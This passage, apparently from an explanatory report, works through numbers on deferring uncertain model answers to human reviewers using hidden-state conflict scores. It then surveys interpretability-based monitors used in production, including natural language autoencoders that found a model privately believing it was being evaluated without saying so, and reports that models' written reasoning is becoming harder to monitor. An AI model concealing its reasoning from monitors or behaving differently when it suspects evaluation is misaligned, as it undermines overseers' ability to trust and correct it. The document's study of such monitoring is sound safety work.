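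| Choice of 150 cases | Model errors among them | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Final decisions right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 30 | 18 | 24 | 794 |
| Output confidence | 75 | 45 | 15 | 830 |
| Confidence and conflict | 90 | 54 | 12 | 842 |

Sending randomly chosen cases to these reviewers does slightly more harm than good, because the model is wrong on 20% of cases and review helps only when it is wrong on more than 25% of those reviewed. Deferring based on output confidence raises the number of right decisions from 800 to 830. Adding the conflict score raises it to 842, so the gain to weigh against the effort of reading hidden states is 12. Comparing the combined rule with no deferral would have attributed all 42 extra right decisions to the conflict score.

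Two controls help explain why the rule catches more errors than the baseline. Suppose the rule catches 90 errors and the baseline catches 75. If shuffling the conflict scores a thousand times catches between 66 and 80 errors in 95% of the runs, the rule's result is unlikely to be luck. But if scores from random components catch 84, nine of the 15 extra errors can be attributed to information found throughout the network. The rule would still be useful, but most of its advantage wouldn't be evidence that competing answers cause errors.

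If the combined rule and the confidence rule select 110 of the same cases, people need to review only 190 of the 1,000 claims to score both. The 40 cases that only the combined rule selects include 25 errors, and the 40 that only the confidence rule selects include 10. After review, only the combined rule leads to the right decision in 21 cases, and only the confidence rule does in 9. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven in about 4% of tests, so a trial of this size can barely detect a gain of 12 correct decisions, and a smaller one could easily miss it.

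Human review can cancel the combined rule's advantage. Suppose the evidence is ambiguous in the 40 cases that only the combined rule selects, and these cases are as hard for reviewers as for the model. Reviewers correct 5 of the 25 errors but make 5 of the 15 right answers wrong. The final total is then 830, the same as with confidence alone, although the conflict score still finds 15 more errors.

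### Internal monitors in production

Developers have begun to use readings of hidden states outside the laboratory. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team turned toward safety work with nearer-term uses. Tools that translate internal activity into text now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

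Part of the motivation is that written reasoning may become a poorer guide to what models compute. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In its *Technical primer* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute describes many monitoring techniques as new, with poorly understood limits, and warns that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops.

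*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one tool of this kind, the natural language autoencoder, which is built from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a hidden state into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not write this in its output.

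These monitors and audits mainly look for misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words. They show that a developer can read hidden states in a working product, but not that the readings identify wrong answers to ordinary questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training also doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful. Planted conflicts would be a natural way to check whether they are. A description of the hidden state should mention Sydney when the prompt has made Sydney a serious rival to Canberra, and leave it out otherwise.
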